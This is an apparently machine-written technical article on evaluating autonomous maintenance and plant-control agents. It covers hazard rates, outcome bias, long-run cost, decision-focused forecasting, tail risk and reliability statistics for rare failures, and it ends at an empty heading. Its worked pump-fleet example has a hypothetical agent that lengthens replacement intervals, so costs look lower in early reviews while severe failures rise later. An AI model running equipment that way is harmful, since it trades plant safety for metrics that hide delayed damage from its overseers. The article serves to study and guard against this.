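# Evaluating Autonomous Maintenance and Process Agents When Failures Are Rare and Consequences Delayed

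## What these agents decide and why their mistakes appear late

A maintenance agent is software that decides, with little or no human approval, when and how to inspect, repair or replace equipment. A process agent is software that sets the operating conditions of a running plant, such as temperatures, flows and loads. Both use information about the equipment to choose actions according to a policy, which is a rule that is either fixed or learned from data. Policies are hard to judge because bad decisions usually don't cause prompt and frequent breakdowns. A neglected bearing can run for a year or more before it fails, and the most serious failures, such as those that start a fire, may happen once in a hundred years of running for any one machine. An agent can therefore cut costs and appear to perform well for a long time while it does harm.

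When a pump's vibration doubles over the winter, from 0.1 to 0.2 inches per second, a maintenance agent can order a new bearing today or wait for the shutdown due in ten weeks and have someone measure the vibration more often until then. Replacing the bearing now means stopping the pump and discarding a part that might have lasted years longer. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) uses the same two readings for two otherwise identical fans, and recommends closer monitoring of the fan at 0.2 because it is nearer to failure. The agent's choice depends on how many weeks the pump has left, which the reading alone does not show.

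A good example of a process agent is the software that controls a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The liquid level in the column affects the quality of the product, and the steam that heats it costs money. Changes in the weather upset both, and operators used to correct for them by adjusting two valves by hand. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the supplier's own account, the software now sets both valves and keeps the level within about 5 percent of its target. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, by trial and error in a simulator of the plant.

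### The vocabulary of maintenance

Corrective maintenance is repair after a failure. Preventive maintenance is work on an item that still functions. Its simplest form follows a schedule based on age or running hours, such as replacing a bearing every three years regardless of its condition. NASA uses "preventive" only for this form. Under condition-based maintenance, people or instruments first assess the item, for instance by its vibration, temperature or the metal particles in its oil, and the work depends on what they find. Predictive maintenance adds a forecast. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* (2019), from a French engineering reference work, treats it as a kind of condition-based maintenance in which the forecast is based on the item's degradation, the worsening of its physical condition over time.

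Whether it makes sense to replace a working part depends on its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an item still working fails now. If $R(t)$ is the probability that a new item survives beyond age $t$, the hazard rate is

$$h(t) = -\frac{R'(t)}{R(t)}.$$

Suppose the hazard rate is constant at 0.1 per year. Then the probability of surviving $t$ years is $R(t)=e^{-0.1t}$, and a ten-year-old item has the same chance of surviving the next year as a new one, about 90 percent. Preventive replacement doesn't reduce the chance of failure here, and may increase it, because new parts can introduce manufacturing and assembly faults. Replacement by age can only help where the hazard rate rises with age, as it does with metal fatigue or abrasion.

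Age-related failures seem to be less common than random ones. NASA compares a 1968 study of airline equipment, a 1973 Swedish study and a 1982 US Navy study, and classes 77 to 92 percent of failures as random and only 8 to 23 percent as age-related. NASA adds that in many cases scheduled overhauls made complex equipment fail more often, because they introduced early failures into a system that had been stable.

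A NASA guide reproduces a test in which thirty identical ball bearings ran until they failed from fatigue. Their lives varied so widely that NASA rules out any effective time-based strategy. That conclusion is a little too strong, and elsewhere in the guide NASA accepts replacement at fixed intervals where fatigue or wear causes failures. The variation makes replacing bearings at a fixed age wasteful, but doing so can still save money if the hazard rate rises with age and a failure in service costs far more than a bearing.

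An item's remaining useful life is the time until it can no longer do its job. It can only be forecast, and the forecast for a single bearing is poor until some sign of degradation appears. In the usual terms, defined in the software vendor Cenosco's handbook *Functions, Functional Failures, and Failure Modes*, the potential failure (P) is when degradation becomes detectable, and the functional failure (F) is when the item stops doing what its owner needs. The time between them is the P-F interval. Apelgren, in *Use P-F Intervals to Map, Avert Failures*, calls it one of the most misunderstood ideas in the field.

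Inspections can miss a failure when the interval between them is longer than the warning period. Suppose a bearing gives eight weeks of warning and a technician measures its vibration every thirteen weeks. If the first sign is equally likely to appear at any moment between two visits, the chance of a visit during the warning period is 8/13, or about 62 percent. The other 38 percent of failures come as a surprise, even if the technician never misses a visit or misreads an instrument. NASA advises cutting the monitoring interval to between a third and a quarter of its length once a reading passes the alert limit, which would turn quarterly checks into checks every three or four weeks, but this helps only after the first alert. Permanent sensors close the gap between visits, but they cannot lengthen a short warning, and NASA cautions that an item's resistance to failure often falls exponentially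 near the end.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

Judging by published work, most maintenance software in 2025 and 2026 still advises, while a smaller number of systems act. The difference is who makes the final decision, and a person may do the manual work in either case. For example, *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google software that prescribes repairs for technicians to carry out.

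The software at Yokkaichi took control of the column in stages. After training in the simulator, it proposed valve settings, which operators typed into the plant's control system. Then, for 35 days from 17 January to 21 February 2022, it set the valves itself. Operators rang a manager several times during this period to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could have stopped it, since the plant had kept its safety instruments and its ordinary control system, and staff can still switch back to that system. A revised version took over in April 2022. After a field test of almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption, which the company believes was the first of its kind for direct control of a plant. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) reported that several agents of the same type were controlling acid gas removal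 at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It published initial savings while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

In maintenance, the nearest equivalent is the repair of servers in data centres. Facebook (2020) described an automatic repair system for its machines and the use of machine learning to predict repairs. Elsewhere, maintenance software tends to recommend actions rather than take them. A typical example is *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026), which presents a language-model agent for chillers, the machines that cool water for large buildings. The agent answers staff questions, sends alerts and makes recommendations.

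Some products on offer in the autumn of 2026 draft work orders for people to approve, and some can create or approve them automatically. *From Sensor Alert To Work Order* (Veerappan, 2026) covers links between sensors and maintenance databases that turn alerts into work orders automatically. *The Fleet Shop Gets an AI Assistant* (Gribbins, 2026) reports on a tool for vehicle fleets that drafts work orders and can approve routine work on its own within limits the fleet sets. For factories, *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems* (Maldeniya, 2026) recommends starting with drafts that people approve and automating more only after checks on the controls and risks.

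Hard numbers on the use of these agents are scarce. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents that use foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind today's chatbots. It classed 75 percent of the systems as prototypes or in early validation, and only eight, or 9.1 percent, as in or near operational use. Of the purposes it recorded, 31 percent were helping a human user and 10 percent were control. These figures come from papers found in a September 2025 search, so they miss systems that companies run without publishing anything about them. They also leave out reinforcement-learning controllers like the one at Yokkaichi, which fall outside the review's definition. A count of plants using these agents would be much more useful, but none seems to exist. There is less doubt about the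 obstacles, and *Industrial Agentic AI* (October 2026) still lists insufficient reliability in autonomous decisions among the main ones.

A system that only gives advice should be evaluated as strictly as one that acts on its own, to the extent that people follow its advice. If a planner approves every work order the system drafts, the system is in effect making the decisions.

### Rare, late and unseen

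Three things make these decisions hard to judge: severe failures are rare, the effects of a decision come late, and nobody sees what the other decision would have led to. Here and below, a severe failure means a rare one whose cost or danger far exceeds that of ordinary breakdowns. The three difficulties can occur separately, though in practice they usually occur together and are easy to mistake for a single problem.

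A robot that tightens bolts and snaps one in every hundred thousand is hard to evaluate only because its failures are rare. The bolt breaks within a second, and we know it would have stayed whole if the robot had stopped at the right torque. Measuring the failure rate just requires a large number of bolts.

An agent might choose the paint for outdoor steelwork. Every panel eventually rusts, so failures are not rare. Even if the painters leave a strip of the old paint on each panel, so that both paints face the same weather, it may take eight years to learn which lasts longer, and adding panels will not shorten the wait.

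The unseen alternative appears by itself in the steam supply of a distillation column. A meter shows the steam use of every hour as soon as the hour is over, so results are both plentiful and prompt. But no meter shows how much steam the operators would have used in that same hour, with the same feed and the same weather. Yokogawa credits its software at Yokkaichi with a 40 percent cut in steam use, and such a figure is only as good as the estimate of what the operators would have done. Neither a larger plant nor a longer wait supplies that estimate. It takes a comparison, either with similar hours under the operators or with a model of the column. (A simulator can run the same hour twice, which is part of the appeal of simulated tests for language-model agents.)

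### A fleet of 200 pumps

The example from here on is an invented fleet of 200 similar pumps whose bearings wear out. Usually someone notices the noise or vibration and changes the bearing, which counts as an ordinary repair. About twice a year, a bearing somewhere in the fleet seizes, the shaft seal fails and the pump's contents escape, which counts as a severe failure. Two severe failures a year among 200 pumps is a rate of 0.01 per pump-year (one pump running for one year). At that rate, a single pump has an 82 percent chance of running for twenty years without a severe failure.

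Suppose that the staff have always replaced bearings at the age of three years. The ages in the fleet then run evenly from zero to three, and about 67 pumps get a new bearing each year. A maintenance agent takes over and raises the limit to five years. Suppose also that the rate of severe failures is 0.01 per pump-year for bearings up to three years old and 0.03 for older ones. The change is therefore bad for safety, whatever it does for costs. Leaving aside the few bearings that staff replace after a failure, the next three years look like this:

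| Year after the change | Planned replacements, old policy | Planned replacements, agent | Average number of pumps with bearings over three years old, agent | Expected severe failures, old policy | Expected severe failures, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0 | 33 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 67 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 67 | 67 | 133 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

The full saving begins on the first day, because no bearing reaches the new limit for two years. The harm develops later, as the bearings age. In the first year, only 33 pumps on average run past the old limit, and the extra 0.02 severe failures per pump-year adds up to 0.7 of a severe failure across them. A manager who reviews the agent after twelve months finds that planned replacements have stopped and that the fleet has had perhaps two or three severe failures, as in an ordinary year. By the third year, the expected number of severe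 failures has more than doubled, and the saving in replacements has temporarily disappeared.

A real plant would not have this table, because once the agent is in charge, the plant's records contain only results under the agent. The plant has to estimate what the old policy's results would have been. The same gap exists for each pump. If the agent orders a new bearing and the pump keeps running, the maintenance log looks the same whether the old bearing would have lasted another week or another four years.

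## What makes a maintenance decision good

People judge maintenance decisions by three standards and often mix them up. The simplest is the outcome, such as whether the pump kept running. The second is the expected cost, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible costs, given the information available at the time. The third is whether the procedure was sound, meaning that the agent read the relevant measurements, used defensible probabilities and stayed within its limits.

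### Two deferrals

Suppose a pump has an old bearing and a shutdown is due in ten weeks. Replacing the bearing costs 1 unit during the shutdown, or 3 units if staff stop the pump to do it today. If the bearing fails before the shutdown, the total cost is 10 units. With a probability $p$ of failure in those ten weeks, waiting costs $1 + 9p$ on average, so it is cheaper than replacing the bearing today if $p$ is below 2/9, or about 22 percent.

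On pump A, the vibration has doubled and a laboratory has found metal particles in the oil, which together put $p$ at 40 percent. The agent defers the job without opening the laboratory's report, and the bearing survives. On pump B, every reading is steady and $p$ is 2 percent. The agent checks all the readings before deferring the job, but the bearing seizes in the sixth week.

Judged by expected cost, deferring replacement was a mistake for pump A and the right choice for pump B. Waiting cost 4.6 on average for pump A and 1.18 for pump B, while immediate replacement cost 3 for either pump. The outcomes suggest the opposite, because the deferral ended up costing 1 for pump A and 10 for pump B. Reckless deferrals like the one on pump A will look fine 60 percent of the time.

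The procedure matters separately because an agent can make the right choice by accident. An agent that defers every job without reading anything would also have deferred the job on pump B, which was the correct choice by expected cost. "Information available at the time" has to include whatever the agent could easily have checked, such as the oil report. If it covered only what the agent read, an agent could excuse almost any deferral by not checking.

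A sound procedure doesn't guarantee a good decision either, since an agent can follow every step and still use a wrong probability. Judging decisions by expected cost has the same weakness. If the agent supplied the 2 percent probability for pump B, someone needs an independent estimate before accepting the verdict.

### Outcome bias

People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, even when they think they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count.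 Seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people, under a plan registered in advance, and outcomes again affected the ratings.

Another of the 1988 experiments bears more directly on whether to trust an agent. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards on behalf of both of them, with a red card winning each of them 20 dollars. The classmate could draw from a deck that was half red or from one whose make-up nobody knew. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red, and makes less sense after a red one. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for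 them again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 less. The students rewarded good luck over the better decision, and a plant manager who gives an agent more authority after one quiet year may be doing the same.

Outcomes are still sometimes evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can indicate what the decision-maker knew when the judge has no better information, and that outcomes can be used to correct the probabilities in a series of similar decisions. The failure on pump B is weak evidence about that deferral, but if 15 of 100 such deferrals end in failure, the 2 percent estimate was too low.

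### The long-run cost of a policy

For a policy that an agent applies repeatedly, the natural measure of expected cost is the long-run average cost per year. The simplest case is age replacement, in which staff replace a bearing when it fails or when it reaches age $T$, whichever comes first. Let $S(t)$ be the survival function, written earlier as $R(t)$. A planned replacement costs $c_p$ and a failure costs $c_f$, including the new bearing.

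Each new bearing starts a fresh cycle. The cycle ends in a planned replacement with probability $S(T)$ and in a failure with probability $1-S(T)$, so its expected cost is $c_p S(T) + c_f(1-S(T))$. Its expected length is $\int_0^T S(t)\,dt$, because the bearing is still running at age $t$ with probability $S(t)$ and the cycle never goes past $T$. Over many cycles, total cost divided by total time approaches the ratio of the two:

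$$C(T)=\frac{c_p\,S(T)+c_f\,(1-S(T))}{\int_0^T S(t)\,dt}.$$

This is a standard result of renewal theory, the mathematics of processes that repeatedly start over. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) combines the theory with decision trees. It argues that policies from deep reinforcement learning are hard to interpret, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to check the procedure.

Setting the derivative of $C(T)$ to zero gives a simple rule for the best age:

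$$(c_f-c_p)\,h(T)=C(T).$$

The left side, where $h$ is the hazard rate, is the extra cost per year the plant risks by leaving a working bearing in place. The right side is the average cost per year of the whole policy. A bearing should stay in as long as the left side is smaller.

Suppose the pumps' bearing lives follow a Weibull distribution, a common model of lifetimes, with shape 2 and scale 10 years. (A real plant would have to estimate both numbers from its maintenance records, which is difficult.) Then $S(t)=e^{-(t/10)^2}$, the hazard rate is $0.02t$ per year, and the mean life is 8.9 years. Let a planned replacement cost 1 and a failure cost an average of 10 across ordinary and severe failures.

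| Replacement age (years) | Share of bearings that fail first | Average time in service (years) | Cost per pump per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.97 | 0.685 |
| 3 | 9% | 2.91 | 0.609 |
| 3.4 | 11% | 3.27 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 22% | 4.61 | 0.648 |
| 6 | 30% | 5.35 | 0.695 |
| Never | 100% | 8.86 | 1.128 |

The cheapest replacement age is about 3.4 years, well under half the mean life. At that age, 89 percent of the discarded bearings still work, which looks wasteful to anyone who inspects them. Cost changes little near the best age. The old three-year rule costs less than 1 percent more than the best one, but a six-year rule costs about 15 percent more.

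That 15 percent, like the harm from the five-year limit earlier, doesn't show up at the start. Suppose the agent raises the limit to six years instead. Under the old rule, the fleet has about 63 planned replacements and 6 failures a year, for a total of 122 units. Under the new one, the expected figures are:

| Year after the change | Planned replacements | Failures | Cost in the year | Total cost so far | Total so far under the old rule |
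|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.8 | 78 | 78 | 122 |
| 2 | 0 | 11.2 | 112 | 190 | 244 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.3 | 143 | 333 | 366 |
| 4 | 48 | 14.1 | 189 | 522 | 487 |

After one year the agent appears to have cut costs by 36 percent. After three years, cumulative costs are still 9 percent lower, although failures have risen to more than twice their old level. The agent has been using up equipment life that the previous policy paid for, and the accounts don't record that loss. An evaluator can correct for this by counting the fleet's higher average age as a cost, much as a car-hire firm writes down the value of its cars.

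### Accurate forecasts and cheap decisions

Many maintenance agents rely on a model that predicts failures, but a more accurate model does not always lead to better decisions. Suppose that 20 bearings out of 1,000 are about to fail. Model X raises 15 alarms, 12 of them correct, and Model Y raises 58, 18 of them correct. Staff replace every bearing that triggers an alarm, at a cost of 1 each, and every missed failure costs 10. Model X is more accurate, but using it costs 95 in total, compared with 78 for Model Y.

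Model X has higher accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, than model Y (98.9 percent against 95.8). It also has higher precision, the share of alarms that are correct (80 percent against 31). But model X costs 95 units and model Y costs 78. A model that never raised an alarm would be 98 percent accurate, better than model Y, but would cost 200 units. Recall, the share of failures caught, favours model Y here, but it would favour a model that condemned all 1,000 bearings even more. If a failure cost 5 units instead of 10, model X would be cheaper than model Y, at 55 units against 68. No ranking based on these measures alone can be right in both cases, because none of them includes the cost of a failure.

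Forecasts of remaining life have the same problem. An average error in weeks treats a ten-week overestimate the same as a ten-week underestimate, although the first can lead to a seized pump and the second only to an early replacement. Errors also matter much more when a decision is near. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) therefore scores a forecasting algorithm by the maintenance costs it leads to under a stated policy. This score depends on both the algorithm and the policy, and someone has to estimate each cost.

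Xie, Abdin and Fang (2025), in *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics*, went further and trained the forecasting model itself on the cost of its decisions. If the agent schedules a replacement after $z$ cycles of use and the part would have lasted $y$, the cost in their study is

$$c(z;y)=\begin{cases}c_p+c_m\,(y-z) & \text{if } z\le y\\ c_c+c_d\,(z-y) & \text{if } z>y.\end{cases}$$

Here $c_m$ is the value of each cycle of life thrown away, $c_c$ is the cost of a failure, and $c_d$ is the cost of each cycle of interrupted service. In a small calculated example, cost follows accuracy only loosely. Two forecasts with the same 1 percent error led to decisions that cost 4.7 and 2.0 percent more than the best possible decision. Two others with a 2 percent error led to decisions that cost 0.0 and 0.5 percent more. The less accurate forecasts gave better decisions because the agent must choose a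 whole number of cycles, so a small error can lead to the wrong choice while a larger one still leads to the right one.

Their main test used NASA's simulated records of 100 turbofan engines run to failure. A neural network estimated the distribution of each engine's remaining life, and a decision rule then picked a maintenance slot, at intervals of five flights up to 125. One version of the network trained only for accuracy. The other had the same start but spent its last 100 of 300 training steps on decision cost. A planned job cost 50 and a failure 200. The researchers paired each version with two decision rules: choose the slot with the lowest expected cost, or choose the latest slot at which the predicted chance of failure is no more than 1 percent. They trained on 80 engines, tested on the other 20, and repeated the whole exercise 100 times. In the hardest setting, which included engines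 far from failure, the averages were:

| Network trained for | Decision rule | Regret (cost above perfect foresight) | Decisions that end in failure | Average error in predicted life (flights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lowest expected cost | 29.4 | 3.7% | 11.5 |
| Decision cost | Lowest expected cost | 27.5 | 2.8% | 11.1 |
| Accuracy | 1% failure limit | 35.6 | 0.1% | 11.5 |
| Decision cost | 1% failure limit | 27.8 | 2.5% | 16.7 |

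The main result is a 22 percent drop in regret under the 1 percent limit, from 35.6 to 27.8, even though the error in predicted life grew by nearly half. This is good evidence that accuracy and decision quality can move in opposite directions, but weaker evidence for the training method. Most of the same reduction was available without retraining, since switching from the 1 percent limit to the expected-cost rule cuts regret from 35.6 to 29.4. With a decision rule that already takes costs into account, the new training cuts regret by about a further 7 percent.

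The failure column deserves more attention than the regret column. Under the 1 percent limit, decision-trained forecasts raised failures from 0.1 to 2.5 percent of decisions. This was cheaper because a failure cost only four times as much as a planned job, but a plant that had chosen the limit for safety reasons would have had two and a half times as many failures as it allowed. The training had distorted the forecasts to compensate for a cautious rule, so a forecast risk of 1 percent no longer matched an actual risk of 1 percent. The test was also limited because the engines were simulated, with one type of fault and one operating condition, and all 100 repetitions used the same 20 test engines.

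Other studies also report savings from planning directly on cost. Van Oosterom and Mitici (2026), in *End-to-end predict-and-optimize dynamic predictive maintenance planning integrating prognostics*, estimated maintenance costs directly from sensor data for a fleet of short-range electric aircraft. This approach reduced battery failures by 24 percent and total costs by 9.4 percent compared with planning based on forecasts of remaining life. *Decision at First Sight* reports costs 22 to 35 percent lower for fleets of lithium-ion batteries. However, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, show mathematically that training on decisions helps when the model has the wrong form, while ordinary fitting can do better when the model is nearly right.

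### When the average is the wrong target

Average cost is a sensible target when an owner has many pumps, the pumps fail independently, and the owner can afford any single failure. It is a poor target if one failure could close the plant, or if a bad batch of bearings could make dozens of pumps fail together.

Suppose that one way of running a plant costs 100 units every year. Another costs 90 in 99 years out of 100, and 1,090 in the remaining year, when a leak catches fire. Both cost 100 on average. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, separates them. It is the mean cost of the worst cases, for some chosen share such as the worst 5 percent. In symbols, if the cost $L$ varies continuously and $q$ is the level that it exceeds 5 percent of the time, then

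$$\text{CVaR}_{95\%}=E[L \mid L\ge q].$$

For the steady plant, the worst 5 percent of years cost 100 on average. For the other plant, they cost 290 on average, because they include 1 percent of years at 1,090 and 4 percent at 90. The measure is only as accurate as the estimate of that rare 1,090, and getting that estimate from a simulator usually takes special sampling methods.

Using a tail-risk measure such as CVaR doesn't always change the decision. In a small synthetic test, *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (2026) found that schedules based on expected cost and on CVaR were almost identical. The model scheduled most of the maintenance in the first few periods and left out what happened to a machine after its service, so there was probably little risk left for CVaR to reduce.

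CVaR still lets a large enough saving in ordinary years offset a worse fire, which is hard to defend if the fire might kill someone. In that case the plant needs a hard limit, and the agent should minimise cost only among the policies that stay within it. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) similarly schedules overhauls of simulated engines within a fixed budget of crew-hours, which no gain in reliability can justify exceeding.

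A hard limit on severe failures can add little to the cost. About a third of the failures in the pump fleet are severe, two out of six a year. If that share is the same at every age, the cheapest policy, replacement at 3.4 years, leads to 0.011 severe failures per pump-year, so a limit of 0.01 would rule it out. Replacement at three years just meets the limit and costs 0.609 a year instead of 0.606. The six-year rule leads to 0.019, nearly twice the limit.

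## How much a period without failures proves

Under the old three-year rule, the fleet of 200 pumps had about two severe failures a year. Suppose an agent takes over and a year passes without any. We can calculate how much this proves using the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events.

If severe failures happen at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per pump-year, the probability of none in $n$ pump-years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 percent:

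$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200 pump-years the limit is 0.015 per pump-year, which is above the old rate of 0.01, so a year without failures doesn't rule out that the agent has raised the failure rate. If the agent had no effect on the rate, the probability of a year without failures would be $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 percent.

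The harmful agent from earlier, which raised the replacement age to five years, leads to 2.7 expected severe failures in its first year and has a 6.7 percent chance of having none. A year without a severe failure is therefore only about twice as likely under the old rule as under the harmful one. After such a year, a manager who had initially thought the agent equally likely to be harmful or to perform like the old rule should still put the chance of harm at one in three.

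A longer clean record lowers the limit, to 0.01 after 18 months and 0.005 after three years. But even if the agent halved the rate to 0.005, the fleet would have only a 22 percent chance of getting through 18 months without a severe failure, and a 5 percent chance of getting through three years. One failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. A plant that wants to show an improvement therefore usually needs a comparison that allows for some failures.

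### The size of a fair comparison

Suppose the plant assigns 100 pumps at random to the agent and leaves the other 100 under the old rule. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a rate estimated from $n$ pump-years has variance $\lambda/n$, and the difference between the two estimated rates has variance $(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)/n$. At the 5 percent level, the difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as real. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives

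$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)}{(\lambda_0-\lambda_1)^2}.$$

| Severe failures per pump-year, old rule | Severe failures per pump-year, agent | Pump-years needed in each arm | Years with 100 pumps in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4,700 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2,400 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 780 | 8 |

Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes 47 years because the trial has to record about 70 failures, and by then the plant would probably have replaced the pumps. An increase in the rate is quicker to detect, but only because it produces more failures. Unless somebody stopped it early, a trial that detected a doubling would include about 24 severe failures that the old rule would have avoided.

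The plant could shorten the trial, but each way of doing so relies on an assumption. If it puts all 200 pumps under the agent and treats the old rate of 0.01 as known exactly, it needs about 2,600 pump-years, or 13 years. This comparison is valid only if nothing else about the plant has changed. The plant could also pool its results with other plants. Forty-seven plants of the same size could collect enough pump-years in one year, but a one-year trial would miss most of the harm from a higher replacement age.

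### Testing alone and very low failure rates

Aircraft makers and railways faced this problem long before maintenance agents existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets this requirement.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

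Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement still takes too long, because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs, assuming that the trend would continue indefinitely. The last fault that testers needed to find and fix to reach the required reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

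Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian argument. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what somebody believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini began with a flat prior, which treats all rates alike. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the updated distribution of the rate is $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the probability of surviving a further $t$ hours is

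$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t=t_0$, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failure. For an even chance that a system will run for a billion hours without failure, it must first be tested for that long without failing.

A stronger prior is of limited help. In one example from Littlewood and Strigini, somebody who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they gave it a 46 percent chance beforehand. The test raises the probability by just four percentage points.

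A supplier's track record also gives limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successful installations, there would still be a one in twelve chance that the next one fails to meet its target, even if the new plant closely resembles the other ten.

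These arguments apply fully only to very low rates. In a few years, a fleet of 200 can test the pumps' failure rate of 0.01 per year, which is about one failure in a million hours. By the rule of three, the same fleet would have to run for 1,500 years without a fire to show that fires happen no more than once in 100,000 pump-years.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for software that makes few decisions and can be tested quickly. Under the same one-in-a-billion requirement, a system that acts once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 1.3 years of testing. Many maintenance agents are of this kind. If an agent makes one decision per pump per week, and its mistakes should cause fewer than 0.001 severe failures per pump-year, then fewer than one decision in 52,000 can be such a mistake. Showing this would take 156,000 test decisions, all of them correct. At ten seconds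 each, that is 18 days of computing. But someone has to know the right answer in every case, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. In maintenance, the right answer may depend on how long a discarded bearing would have lasted.

The other option is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for British nuclear plants that forbids assuming safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs separate safety systems as well. The pump fleet could have a simple switch that stops any pump that vibrates too much, whatever the agent has decided. Three hundred clean pump-years would put an upper bound of 0.01 per pump-year on dangerous bearing failures, and 300 successful trials of the switch would put an upper bound of 1 percent on its failure rate. Together, these bounds imply at most about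 0.0001 spills per pump-year, with at least 90 percent confidence. Testing for that rate directly would take 30,000 pump-years. This only works if the switch and the agent fail independently, so the switch should not share the agent's vibration sensor.

### What prior knowledge can add

The 95 percent in the rule of three means that a fleet with a failure rate above the limit would have a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit. To get that probability, an evaluator needs a prior, and with few or no failures in the data, the choice of prior largely determines the answer.

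Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, tried to limit the damage a bad prior can do. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the evaluator only for a belief that he or she can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that a self-driving car meets its design target. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target $\varepsilon$, and let $b$ be the higher rate that the evaluator wants to rule out. With a clean record, the worst prior puts all the remaining probability just above $b$. Reaching 95 percent confidence then takes

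$$n=\frac{\ln\left(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\right)}{b-\varepsilon}.$$

The self-driving cars in the table had to be at least as safe as human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their design target was a death rate 100 times lower. For the pumps, the rate to rule out is 0.01 and the target is 0.001.

| Method | Miles without a death | Pump-years without a severe failure |
|---|---|---|
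| Rule of three | 275 million | 300 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 83 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 571 |

The pump trial shrinks from 18 months to five if the evaluator is already 90 percent sure that the target is met, but the trial then raises that confidence only to 95 percent. Most of the evidence has to come from somewhere else, and Zhao and colleagues suggest a safety subsystem simple enough to verify by conventional methods. It is hard to see what would justify 90 percent confidence in a learned maintenance policy that no other plant has used. No number of years without failures can support a claim of performance better than the target, because the prior gives no reason to believe one.

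This method also requires many more miles when failures occur. If the cars had caused 43 deaths, a number consistent with a rate slightly below that of human drivers, supporting the claim would take 79 billion miles under Zhao and colleagues' method, compared with 5 billion in the classical calculation.

A prior that looks neutral can hide strong assumptions. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many demands software must handle without failure to show a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 correctly. Under a uniform prior, the answer was 4,602. When they kept only a few facts about that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, it rose to 46,861. With one failure, the totals were 9,229 and 52,320. When they kept a less informative set of facts, no number of later successes was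 enough to make up for one failure. Much of the confidence under the uniform prior had come from the prior's shape, which no evidence supported.

### What breaks the calculation

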